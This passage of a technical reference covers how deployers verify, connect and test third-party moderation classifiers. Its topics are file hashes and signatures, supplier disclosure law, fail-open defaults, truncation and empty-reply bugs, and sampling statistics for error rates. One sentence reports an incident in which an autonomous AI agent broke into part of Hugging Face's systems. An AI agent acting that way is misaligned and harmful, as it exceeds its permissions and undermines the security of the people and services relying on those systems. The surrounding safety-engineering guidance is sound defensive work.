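The usual fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code calculated with a standard formula from the file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A deployer calculates the code for its own copy and compares it with the one the maker published. A match shows that the deployer's copy is identical to the maker's file.

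The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published fingerprint. Someone who takes over a publisher's page can replace both the file and its fingerprint, and the two will still match. A deployer can guard against this by recording the fingerprint of the file it tested and checking the file against that record every time the software loads the classifier.

Saraf and Balassiano similarly recommend downloading a specific commit (one saved state of the model's files) instead of the newest version under the name. If a stranger took over the name, the new page wouldn't contain the old commit, so the download should fail with an error instead of silently loading a different classifier. They also advise keeping a scanned copy in storage that the deployer controls.

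A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The method that Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop works in three steps:

1. The publisher makes a list of all the model's files and their hashes. NVIDIA does this for every model it hosts in its own catalogue.
2. The publisher signs the list with a secret key or a verified online identity.
3. The deployer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

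The signature check fails if someone has altered a file. If an impostor has signed its own model, the check succeeds but shows the impostor's identity, so the deployer has to know whose signature to expect. Google (2023) therefore argued that signatures would make tampered models detectable, or at least traceable to whoever tampered with them.

Neither method shows that a classifier works well. Google (2025) notes that signing protects users only if the systems that trained the model were secure. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which harmful software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. Signatures also don't yet include information about the training data, though OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the standard, has described adding data sources as future work. If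 Falconsai signed its classifier, deployers would know that the file came from Falconsai, but they would learn nothing more about the 80,000 training images.

Fingerprints are still worth the small effort. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. A deployer who had already recorded its classifier's fingerprint could confirm in seconds that its own file was unchanged, while others had to rely on the company's statement.

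None of this works for a hosted classifier because the deployer never receives a file. The deployer has only a version name and the supplier's promise that the name still refers to the same model.

### What must suppliers disclose?

The law gives deployers little help in getting this information. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them under their own authority. As Raman and colleagues explain, a deployer that significantly modifies a general-purpose model may also take on a provider's duties. A company that retrains a guard model on its own rules should therefore check whether it has those duties.

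Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers of many open-weight models don't have to give the technical information, but they must still publish the summary. A classifier that does one narrow job probably isn't a general-purpose model, even if its maker built it from one. The Act's stricter documentation rules cover high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary content moderation.

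Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries, except small ones, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms must break these figures down by language. This requirement applies whether a platform built its classifier or bought it, so the platform needs error rates for its own traffic and can't just copy the supplier's.

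Article 15 doesn't specify which error rate to report. A platform could count only removals it reversed on appeal, which would reveal some false positives but none of the harmful content its classifier missed. A product that isn't an intermediary, such as a company's own image generator, may not have to report anything.

In 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom proposed that some services should use automated tools to detect certain illegal or harmful content, if suitable tools exist. The services would have to assess a tool's accuracy, effectiveness and freedom from bias. A service can't do this for a third-party classifier unless it gets good information from the supplier or runs its own tests.

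American guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitor the pre-trained models they use, and plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems. It doesn't oblige a supplier to answer a deployer's questions.

A deployer therefore has to get most of the record through its contract. It can ask for the labelling instructions, the data sources, the parent models, error rates by language and group, and notice before any change. A large customer has a fair chance of getting some of this, but users of a free service or a model downloaded from a hobbyist have almost no bargaining power. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, have had to rely on a public request to Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines before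 Perspective closes.

They also conclude that no available classifier both keeps a citable version and states clearly what it measures. That seems too strict for open-weight guard models, because a deployer can keep the files unchanged and write its own policy. One of their objections is that people rarely track changes to such policies. A deployer can fix this by saving each version of its policy with the classifier's fingerprint and the threshold used.

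## Which failures come from the way a classifier is connected to the product?

A classifier protects a product only if the deployer's own code sends it the content, interprets its reply and blocks whatever it flags. If that code fails at any of these steps, a deployer with the right classifier file and a full record of its origins can still get no protection.

A small mistake in that code can disable the whole check. Suppose a guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer writes code that allows content whenever the answer contains "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains "safe", the product allows everything, even though the guard model's answers are correct.

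### Text beyond the limit

Every classifier has a maximum input length. Perspective's undocumented limit was 501 characters, or about 85 English words. Hartmann and colleagues credit this finding to Talas and Hutchings (2023). A deployer who sent a 2,000-character comment got back an ordinary score based on only the first quarter of the text. If the comment contained one abusive sentence at a random position, there was about a three-in-four chance that Perspective did not score that sentence.

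Current limits can be much higher. Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, checks up to 65,536 tokens for harmful content. A token is about four characters of text, so the limit is roughly 262,000 characters. If a longer text triggers no match, the filter returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". Code that blocks only matches would let the text through. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 MB.

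These rules change. An earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation warned that detection became less accurate above the limit "but no error is returned". Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* show that Google Cloud added a status for skipped detection, "SKIP_DETECTION", in July 2025, when the limit for one filter was 10,000 tokens. A developer should therefore send an over-long text and check what comes back.

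Amazon Web Services reports how many characters its filter checked and how many there were in total (*GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*). If the two numbers differ, some text went unchecked.

Downloadable classifiers also have input length limits. BERT, the language model behind one version of Detoxify, can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,000 characters. Guard models usually accept more, but the policy, the conversation and the response must all fit within the limit together.

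A deployer can split a long text into pieces and score each one, but this produces more wrong flags. If a classifier wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about 29% of harmless ten-piece documents.

### Empty replies recorded as scores

Some deployers use a general language model as a classifier by asking it for a risk score. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the cap on output tokens. If the cap is too low, the model reaches it while still reasoning and returns an empty reply with no error message. The deployer therefore has to decide how their code should treat an empty reply.

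Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes running into this problem by accident. In a first trial with a cap of 16 tokens, reasoning models returned nothing, and Leong's code recorded each empty reply as 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models seemed to score every prompt, harmless or harmful, at about 1.0, which Leong initially blamed on the models' training. Leong later retested nine of the 12 with a cap of at least 200 tokens, and all nine gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.0.

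Leong then tested three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a 16-token cap, none returned a valid score. With a 500-token cap, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, and each had an AUC of 100%. If a product used the 16-token cap and treated empty replies as safe, it would let every harmful prompt through. Leong has no data on how common such low caps are.

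A cap between these extremes may be harder to notice. The table shows how many tokens o3 needed, estimated from curves Leong fitted to the results.

| Share of replies with a valid score | Simple harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 tokens | 117 tokens |
| 90% | 59 tokens | 164 tokens |

At a cap of 80 tokens, the curve for harmless prompts implies that more than 99% would get a valid score, but only 13% of the harmful prompts did. A developer who tried the system with a few everyday questions would conclude that it worked, even though most harmful prompts like Leong's would get no valid score.

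The harmful prompts also ended in a string of machine-generated characters, so their length or strangeness may explain the extra reasoning better than their harmfulness does. The curves are approximate because Leong tested only about 20 harmful prompts for most settings. With a cap of 175 tokens, more than 90% of these prompts should have received a valid score, but only 80% did. A cap of several hundred tokens would be safer for deployers.

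More tokens don't always solve the problem. In the retest with at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of the ten harmful prompts. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failed check, never as a safe result.

A reply can also contain a number that isn't a valid score. Leong's code misread the replies for two harmless prompts and recorded scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then reduced both scores to 1.0, which turned them into false alarms. Code that rejected any number outside the scale would have caught both errors.

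### Instructions and templates

The accuracy of a general model also depends on how the deployer words the request. When Qu and colleagues compared image classifiers, they gave GPT-4V three different instructions for the same pictures:

- The first simply asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and its F1 was 0.61.
- The second added definitions of harmful content, and its F1 was 0.68.
- The third also told it to forget its own definition of unsafe images, and its F1 was 0.71.

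The team's main results used a majority vote of the three answers, which also had an F1 of 0.71. Voting therefore tripled the number of requests without improving on the best single instruction, but a deployer needs labelled pictures to find out which instruction is best.

Some answers were neither "safe" nor "unsafe". The team counted refusals as "unsafe" and assigned unclear answers, about 0.1% of the total, to one of the two labels at random. That is harmless in a benchmark, but a product that did the same would label about 1,000 of every million pictures at random.

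A guard model can also make errors if the deployer's code formats input differently from the model's training data. The supplier trains the model on text in a fixed template, which sets the order of the policy, the conversation and the markers between them. The model still returns a verdict if the deployer uses a different template, and there is little published evidence on how much this reduces accuracy. A deployer can avoid most of the risk by using the supplier's template code and checking that the supplier's examples give the expected results.

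A guard model may keep using its own output format after the deployer changes the policy text, as Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner did in Li and colleagues' tests. If the deployer's code checks only for the deployer's category names, it may find none in the reply and allow content that the guard model correctly labeled unsafe.

### Missing context

"I'm going to kill you tonight" is banter between two friends about to play a video game, but a threat when sent to a former partner. Perspective scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so it would have given both messages the same score. Hartmann and colleagues point out that most classifiers at the time worked this way. They link missing context to errors such as flagging people who quote abuse to oppose it.

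Newer guard models can judge a whole conversation, but only if the deployer's code sends it. Many companies route requests through a gateway, software that sits between their products and the AI models. The gateway company Kong offers an add-on that connects to Model Armor and inspects one message or response at a time. If a user discusses a medicine with a chatbot and then asks "How much would be fatal?", that message alone doesn't show what the question is about.

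Sending the classifier the whole conversation can cause other failures. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that combining several messages makes the check less accurate. A long conversation may also exceed the input limit, and one harmful message near the start could cause the classifier to flag every later turn.

### When the classifier doesn't answer

A hosted classifier will sometimes be slow or unavailable. The deployer then has to choose whether to allow unchecked content (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Often a supplier or software developer has already made that choice.

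Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered and the response carries the normal success code. The only sign is an error message in the filter results that reads "The contents are not filtered".

Google's platform for its Gemini models also fails open. It skips screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in the region, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a normal answer therefore doesn't prove that screening happened. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, advises deployers to log skipped checks separately from clean results.

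The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, wrote a plugin that skips the Perspective check if no score arrives within 300 milliseconds. Perspective normally took about 100 milliseconds, so a roughly threefold slowdown would have caused the plugin to skip the check. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway with the opposite default.

| Software | Default when the check fails or takes too long |
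|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models | Allows, with an error message in the results |
| Google Cloud's Gemini platform | Allows |
| Coral Project's plugin | Skips the check after 300 milliseconds |
| API7's gateway | Blocks |

Either choice can cause many errors. Suppose the product in the earlier example receives its one million messages evenly over a day, and the classifier is down for 15 minutes. About 10,400 messages arrive in that time, of which 52 are harmful. At the error rates used earlier, failing open lets through 41 harmful messages that the classifier would have caught, while failing closed blocks about 10,000 harmless messages that it would have allowed.

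A deployer might reasonably accept the 41 harmful messages in a comment section. An image generator that could produce sexual pictures of children should stop working until the classifier recovers. As a compromise, a comment section can hold new messages until its classifier recovers. A chatbot's users expect an immediate answer, so it can instead switch to a smaller classifier on the deployer's own machines.

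Heavy traffic can have the same effect as an outage. Google Cloud limits each project to 1,200 direct Model Armor queries per minute by default. A product that checked a million prompts and a million responses a day would average 1,389 queries per minute, so many of its checks would fail unless the deployer arranged a higher quota.

Code can also treat a block as an outage. When Microsoft's filter rejects a prompt, it returns an error with the code "content_filter". If the deployer's software responds to every error by sending the prompt to a backup model with no filter, that model will receive the prompts that the filter rejected.

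### Default settings that check less than expected

Google's floor settings let a deployer apply Model Armor to every Gemini request in a project. The command that turns this on starts the filter in "inspect only" mode, which detects violations but doesn't block them. This is a sensible way to begin because the deployer can see how many harmless requests the filter would block, but if the deployer never changes the mode, the filter will never block a violation.

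Other defaults leave part of the traffic unchecked. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, by default Kong's add-on for AWS's filter checks only what users send. The deployer has to switch on the check of the model's answers, which many products also rely on.

Some classifiers also skip certain kinds of input. Google's Gemini integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, though a deployer can send them to Model Armor separately. Microsoft's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A product could therefore block a typed threat but accept the same threat in a PDF or voice recording.

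### Text that appears before the check finishes

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. By default, Microsoft's filter checks each section of text before showing it, so the answer appears in bursts. Deployers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows text immediately and checks it afterwards. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the harmful passage, so a user could see roughly 170 words before the answer stops.

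AWS offers the same choice, also with the safer mode as the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. A deployer who relies on masking to hide customers' phone numbers would lose that protection by switching to asynchronous mode.

Microsoft initially required customers to apply for approval to use the asynchronous filter because some harmful text might reach users (Microsoft, 2023). It has since opened the option to all customers, and developers may now come across it as a way to improve speed. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, lists switching to the asynchronous filter among the fixes users have reported for text that streams slowly and unevenly.

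The faster mode can be reasonable for an internal programming tool, which is one of Microsoft's examples. In a public chatbot, the deployer needs code that removes the harmful text from the screen when the warning arrives, but the user may already have read or copied it by then.

Even when text is held back for checking, the check can be inaccurate because the filter may judge each section separately. Kong's add-on for AWS's filter lets the deployer choose the section size, with 50 tokens (about 200 characters) given as an example. Smaller sections let the gateway stop a harmful answer sooner, but they give the classifier less context, and a harmful sentence may be split between two sections.

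## How should a deployer test an inherited classifier before relying on it?

A deployer should run the classifier on its own traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, have people label a sample, and compare the error rates with limits set in advance. Wrong flags can be measured with relatively few labels, but measuring missed harm takes far more because nearly everything a classifier allows is harmless.

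The full test has seven steps:

1. Write down what the product forbids and allows.
2. Match each rule to the classifier's categories.
3. Draw a sample of the product's own traffic and label it.
4. Measure the FPR and FNR by category, language and group.
5. Choose thresholds by weighing the cost of each kind of error.
6. Send test items through the finished product, not just the classifier.
7. Record every version and setting, and compare the results with the limits.

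### Writing the policy and matching the categories

The policy has to be specific enough for two strangers to label the same item the same way. "No sexual content" is too vague. A usable rule would specify whether it covers swimwear, breastfeeding, medical diagrams and painted nudes, and include one example of allowed content and one of prohibited content.

The deployer then writes each rule next to the category that should cover it. Some rules will have no category. For example, OpenAI's moderation service has none for a marketplace's ban on requests to pay outside its app. Other rules may need several categories. The deployer can use the highest score among them, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their 2025 audit, but each extra category adds wrong flags. If 13 categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag about 12%.

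The first list of categories is often incomplete. The delivery company DoorDash moderates chats between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) explains that the company had to add a "disrespect" category after launch because most of the complaints that reached its staff were about disrespect. Reading a few hundred past complaints before choosing a classifier would help a deployer catch such gaps.

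### Running the classifier without letting it block

DoorDash's chats carry more than four million messages a day. Before blocking anything, the company sent messages to a free moderation service in the background for about six weeks and only recorded the results. It found that a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. Pereira says this figure shaped the whole design because a cheap model could clear most messages.

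A deployer with an existing filter should leave it on during such a trial. A new product has no traffic, so its deployer can start with traffic from invited testers or a similar feature, then repeat the test once real users arrive. The sample should be random and cover at least a full week, since weekend and weekday traffic may differ. It will probably contain private messages, so the deployer should remove names and limit who can read it.

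User complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. DoorDash took its first unsafe training examples from safety complaints, which were mostly about extreme messages because people seldom report milder ones. The resulting model scored nearly everything as either fine or terrible. A test set made from complaints would also contain few milder messages, so a classifier could pass it while missing most moderate abuse.

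### Getting labels that people agree on

Two people should label each item independently, without seeing the classifier's score, and a third should settle disagreements. The share of items the first two agree on can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose they label 1,000 messages and each marks 30 as harmful, with only 10 in common. They still agree on 960 messages, or 96%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

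kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 3% of messages at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. This low value suggests that the two people understand the policy differently.

The image-sharing company Pinterest uses kappa this way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a low value prompts a review of the policy or the training. Pinterest also compares labels with a "golden set" labelled by experts. If labellers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding of a rule, which clearer training may fix.

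Some items will remain disputed. A deployer can calculate the error rates with and without them to see whether they matter. If a classifier misses 20 of 200 harmful items and 8 of those misses are disputed, the false negative rate is 10% with the disputed items and about 6% (12/192) without them.

Labeling more test examples doesn't help if reviewers stop paying attention. DoorDash lets staff test a moderation setup on past messages and mark each result as correct or incorrect. Pereira recommends labeling about 1,000 examples, because when the company tried more, people "would just answer with anything".

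### Wrong flags are cheap to measure

To measure the FPR, people need to label only the messages that the classifier flags. The classifier from the earlier example has an FPR of 3.3% and an FNR of 20.9%. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, it will flag about 368 of 10,000 random messages, and people will find that about 328 of those are harmless. The other 9,632 include so few harmful messages that counting them all as harmless barely changes the result, so the FPR is about 328 divided by 9,960, or 3.3%.

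The same shortcut works for each language or group, but the deployer needs enough messages from each. This formula gives the number of harmless items needed per group to tell two false positive rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, apart:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling an FPR of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 harmless items per group. With only 200 per group, the classifier would wrongly flag about 4 items in one group and 8 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

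Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. If a deployer compares ten groups that the classifier treats equally, there is about a 40% chance that at least one comparison will appear to show a real difference. Before acting on the worst result, the deployer should test that group again with new messages.

### How many harmful items are enough?

The FNR is measured on harmful items, which are much harder to collect than benign ones. The table shows how uncertain an FNR estimate of 10% is at different sample sizes.

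| Result | 95% interval for the FNR |
|---|---|
| 2 misses in 20 harmful items | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 10 misses in 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 20 misses in 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 100 misses in 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

These are Wilson intervals, which many statistics packages can calculate. For an observed rate *p* among *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, the formula is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

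The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly on small samples. It gives an interval from −3% to 23% for 2 misses in 20, and from 0% to 0% for no misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that these intervals often fail to contain the true value in small tests of language models, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

If a classifier catches all *n* harmful items in a test, its false negative rate (FNR) could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A test with no misses in 300 harmful items therefore shows only that the FNR is probably below 1%.

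At a base rate of 0.5%, a deployer would have to label about 40,000 random messages to find 200 harmful ones. Harmful messages are even rarer among those the classifier allows. In the earlier example of one million messages, it allowed 963,210, of which 1,045 (0.11%) were harmful. A random sample of 3,000 allowed messages would contain about three harmful ones. If reviewers found exactly three, the 95% interval for the FNR would run from about 8% to 42%.

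Few deployers could afford to label enough randomly sampled items to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculate in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this takes about 96,000 labels.

### Finding misses by score band

A deployer can learn more from the same number of labels by sorting the allowed messages into bands by risk score and sampling each band separately. The scores should come from a second classifier, because the one being tested gave all these messages low scores and may score harm it doesn't recognise close to zero.

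Suppose the deployer labels 1,000 messages from each of three bands:

| Second classifier's score | Allowed messages | Harmful in 1,000 labelled | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13,210 | 50 | 661 |
| Middle | 150,000 | 2 | 300 |
| Low | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |

People found 52 harmful messages instead of about three. Dividing 52 by 3,000 would give a miss rate of 1.7%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many high-scoring messages. The deployer corrects for this by reweighting, or multiplying each band's rate by the number of messages in the band:

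estimated misses = sum over all bands of (messages in band × harmful found / messages labelled)

This gives about 961 missed messages. The classifier caught 3,955, so the estimated FNR is 961 / (961 + 3,955), or 19.5%, close to the true 20.9%. If the low band contained the remaining 84 missed messages, a random sample would have needed about 8,600 labels to be equally precise.

This method is least reliable in the low band. Finding no harm in 1,000 of its messages means the harmful rate is probably below 0.3%, but that could still be 2,400 missed messages. A single harmful message in the sample would have added 800 to the estimate. A deployer that needs a firm upper limit should therefore label more messages from the low band, even though most of them will be harmless.

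Wei and colleagues recommend using bands with equal numbers of messages and labelling a small pilot sample from each to decide how to divide the remaining labels among them. In a simulation on news comments, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit communities, the reduction was 15% to 42%. A poor second classifier makes the reduction smaller but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide what is harmful.

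The Reddit results also show why a deployer should check the intervals around its estimates. From 400 labelled comments, Wei and colleagues estimated that personal attacks made up 7% of visible comments in r/politics, with an interval of 6.4% to 7.6%. Their own sample-size calculations imply roughly 5% to 9% for that many labels. Their conclusion still holds, because even if the true rate was 5%, moderators had removed no more than about 14% of the attacks.

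Pinterest uses a version of this method without fixed bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes giving each item a chance of selection proportional to its number of views times its risk score, then correcting for those chances. In three policy areas, harmful items were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone. But favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

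### Using a language model to label

Pinterest has a language model label most of its samples, which costs about 95% less than human review. Before using such a model, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people and requires the difference to be within a set tolerance.

When harm is rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of items are harmful and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the items it marks are harmless. People make such mistakes too, so someone should recheck every allowed message that a labeller marks as harmful.

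This suggests a way for a small team to estimate the FNR with few human labels. Suppose a language model labels 100,000 of the allowed messages, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly marking 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will mark about 198 messages, and people who check them will find that 98 are harmful. Scaling up to all the allowed messages gives an estimated FNR of about 19%.

The estimate will be too low if the language model misses the same harm as the classifier. If the model caught only half of the harmful messages that the classifier missed, the estimated FNR would be 12% instead of the true 21%. The team can check for this by labelling some of the messages that the model marked harmless, especially in languages or dialects that it may handle badly.

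Using a language model also reduces how much disturbing material people have to see, which is one of Pinterest's reasons for doing so. Sampling by score band increases that exposure. In the example, it raised the number of harmful messages from about three to 52. Labellers should know this beforehand and be free to skip items or stop. The deployer can show images as small, blurred, greyscale previews that labellers enlarge only when necessary.

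### Tests that need few harmful examples

Before anyone labels harmful content, a deployer can learn a lot about bias by swapping group names in its own harmless messages. This method has been used to audit hosted text services.

Suppose a deployer swaps "gay" for "straight" in 300 harmless messages. The classifier flags 20 messages only in the "gay" version and 3 only in the "straight" version. If the word made no difference, each of the 23 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 2,000 tests. The messages need to differ substantially from one another, because 300 versions of the same five sentences would provide much weaker evidence.

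The test should include several words for each group. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, "LGBTQ+" raised scores by 0.05 on average, about a fifth as much as "gay". Their template sentences contained no terms for disability, so they could not draw a firm conclusion about disabled people. Swapping one term for another can also change a sentence's meaning, so a person should read each pair of sentences before the test.

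For problems that swaps miss, such as bias against a dialect, the deployer needs a control set, a fixed collection of items with known answers. A harmless control set might include:

- everyday messages written by people who use the dialect
- posts that quote abuse to object to it
- reclaimed slurs, if the policy allows them
- medical images, beach photographs and family pictures
- ordinary portraits of women and men with different skin tones

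A smaller set of harmful examples should include politely worded abuse as well as slurs. Because people choose these examples by hand, the results can show that the classifier has a weakness but not how often it will matter in the product.

The deployer can also make small changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as saving a picture at a lower resolution or adding a harmless paragraph to a message. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) suggests similar tests in its sample questions for companies that make tools to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content. These tests vary image resolution, text length and video frame rate.

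### Choosing a threshold from the cost of errors

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful item than to block a harmless one. We can apply the error rates of the two thresholds from the first example in this reference to one million messages, of which 5,000 are harmful.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 99,500 | 19,900 |

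The lower threshold catches 1,000 more harmful messages but wrongly flags 79,600 more harmless ones. It is therefore better only if missing one harmful message is worse than wrongly blocking about 80 harmless ones. Few people would accept that trade for mild insults, but many would for credible threats of violence. The deployer should choose a separate threshold for each category, and the people responsible for the policy should agree on the trade-off before they see the results.

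If the scores are well calibrated for the product's own base rate, the deployer can set the blocking threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. For example, if a miss is 20 times as bad, the product should block anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, or about 4.8%. Most suppliers' scores need converting before a deployer can use them this way.

A threshold chosen to fit one sample may do worse on another. To avoid overestimating its performance, the deployer can choose the threshold on half of the labelled items and measure the error rates on the other half.

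### Testing the connected product

So far, the tests have measured only the classifier. The deployer should also send items through the finished product and check what a user would see. It helps to start with a harmful example that the classifier flags when called directly, since the fault must then lie in the connection if the product lets it through. The deployer can repeat the example:

- at the end of a text longer than the input limit
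- in every file type and language that the product accepts
- in the model's answer as well as the user's message
- while the classifier is switched off or slow to respond
- with an empty or badly formatted reply from the classifier

In the last two cases, the product should handle the failed check as the deployer decided, and the log should record that the check didn't happen.

### Setting limits and keeping a record

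The deployer should set acceptance limits before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieves. For example, Tian and colleagues suggest requiring a language model to beat a non-expert person by 5% on a measure that combines both error rates before it goes into production.

A limit should apply to the worse end of the interval, not just the observed rate. The table shows how this might work.

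| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR for threats | 15% | 20 of 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | Pass |
| FPR for all messages | 4% | 328 of 9,960 | 3.0% to 3.7% | Pass |
| FPR for one dialect | 4% | 40 of 1,140 | 2.6% to 4.7% | Test more |

The dialect result of 3.5% is below the limit, but the true rate could be above 4%. Similarly, if the classifier had missed 10 of 100 threats, its FNR would still have been 10%, but it would not have passed because the interval would have reached 17.4%.

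The record should include the classifier's version or file fingerprint, the thresholds, the policy, the instructions or template, the test items and the raw scores. Ofcom would also ask developers how they set thresholds, how they control versions and whether others could reproduce the results. Its sample questions require an FPR and give the most points for independently checked results broken down by content type, language and scenario. They list the FNR only among other relevant measures, so a deployer that puts these questions to its own supplier should require the FNR too.

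### Material that is illegal to hold

A deployer can't lawfully collect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so it has to rely on test results from bodies with legal authority to handle that material. It can ask the supplier when the test was run, who ran it, which version of the classifier it covered, and what kinds of images it included. Ofcom expects even developers who can't view the data themselves to ask the organisation that holds it for the information or a summary.

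An officially accredited classifier could have good documentation even though no independent body has measured its accuracy. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom supported accreditation based on audits and rejected compulsory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

In November 2025, the UK government also announced a change to the law that would let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, check whether AI models can produce CSAM, as the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. A government policy paper describes a legal defence for people authorised by a minister. The plan was aimed at models that generate images, so a deployer shouldn't assume that it covers tests of a classifier.

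A deployer can still test the rest of the system. The deployer can measure how often the classifier wrongly flags lawful pictures, such as family photographs, and ask the supplier for a harmless test file that always triggers a match. If the classifier flags a real upload during the trial, ordinary labellers shouldn't open it or copy it into a test set. The deployer needs trained staff and a reporting procedure before the trial begins.

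### What to do after a poor result

**Changing the threshold** is the easiest remedy, and it works when harmful items mostly score higher than harmless ones but the cutoff is in the wrong place. If the classifier wrongly flags too much content in only one language, as Perspective did in German, the deployer can set a separate threshold for that language. No threshold will help if the classifier doesn't cover the category of harm, or if harmful and harmless items get the same scores.

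**Retraining** can teach an open-weight classifier the deployer's own rules, and it made a large difference for Roblox. It requires people who know how to train models and new labelled examples, which the deployer must keep separate from the test items. It also usually has to be repeated. DoorDash has trained its small chat classifier nine times, most recently because the classifier didn't recognise abusive abbreviations. A team without these skills may be able to get some of the benefit by rewriting the policy in a guard model's instructions, if tests show that the model follows them. Users of a hosted classifier usually can't retrain it.

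**A second classifier** can reduce either misses or wrong flags, depending on how the deployer combines the two. Blocking whatever either one flags reduces misses but adds wrong flags. DoorDash instead uses a small classifier to clear more than 90% of messages and a language model to score the rest for things like threats, profanity and sexual content. Suppose the first model catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second correctly classifies 90% of what it receives. Used this way, the two would catch 85.5% of harmful messages and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones.

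However, the second model never receives the messages that the first one clears. DoorDash's language model might have recognized the abusive abbreviations, but the small classifier had already cleared those messages. A deployer with this design should therefore set the first model's threshold low and check the messages it clears for misses.

DoorDash recorded roughly 50% fewer incidents of verbal abuse after introducing the system. Pereira describes a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed to the drop. Besides detecting abuse, the system also hid swear words, blocked insults and offered to cancel the order after a threat.

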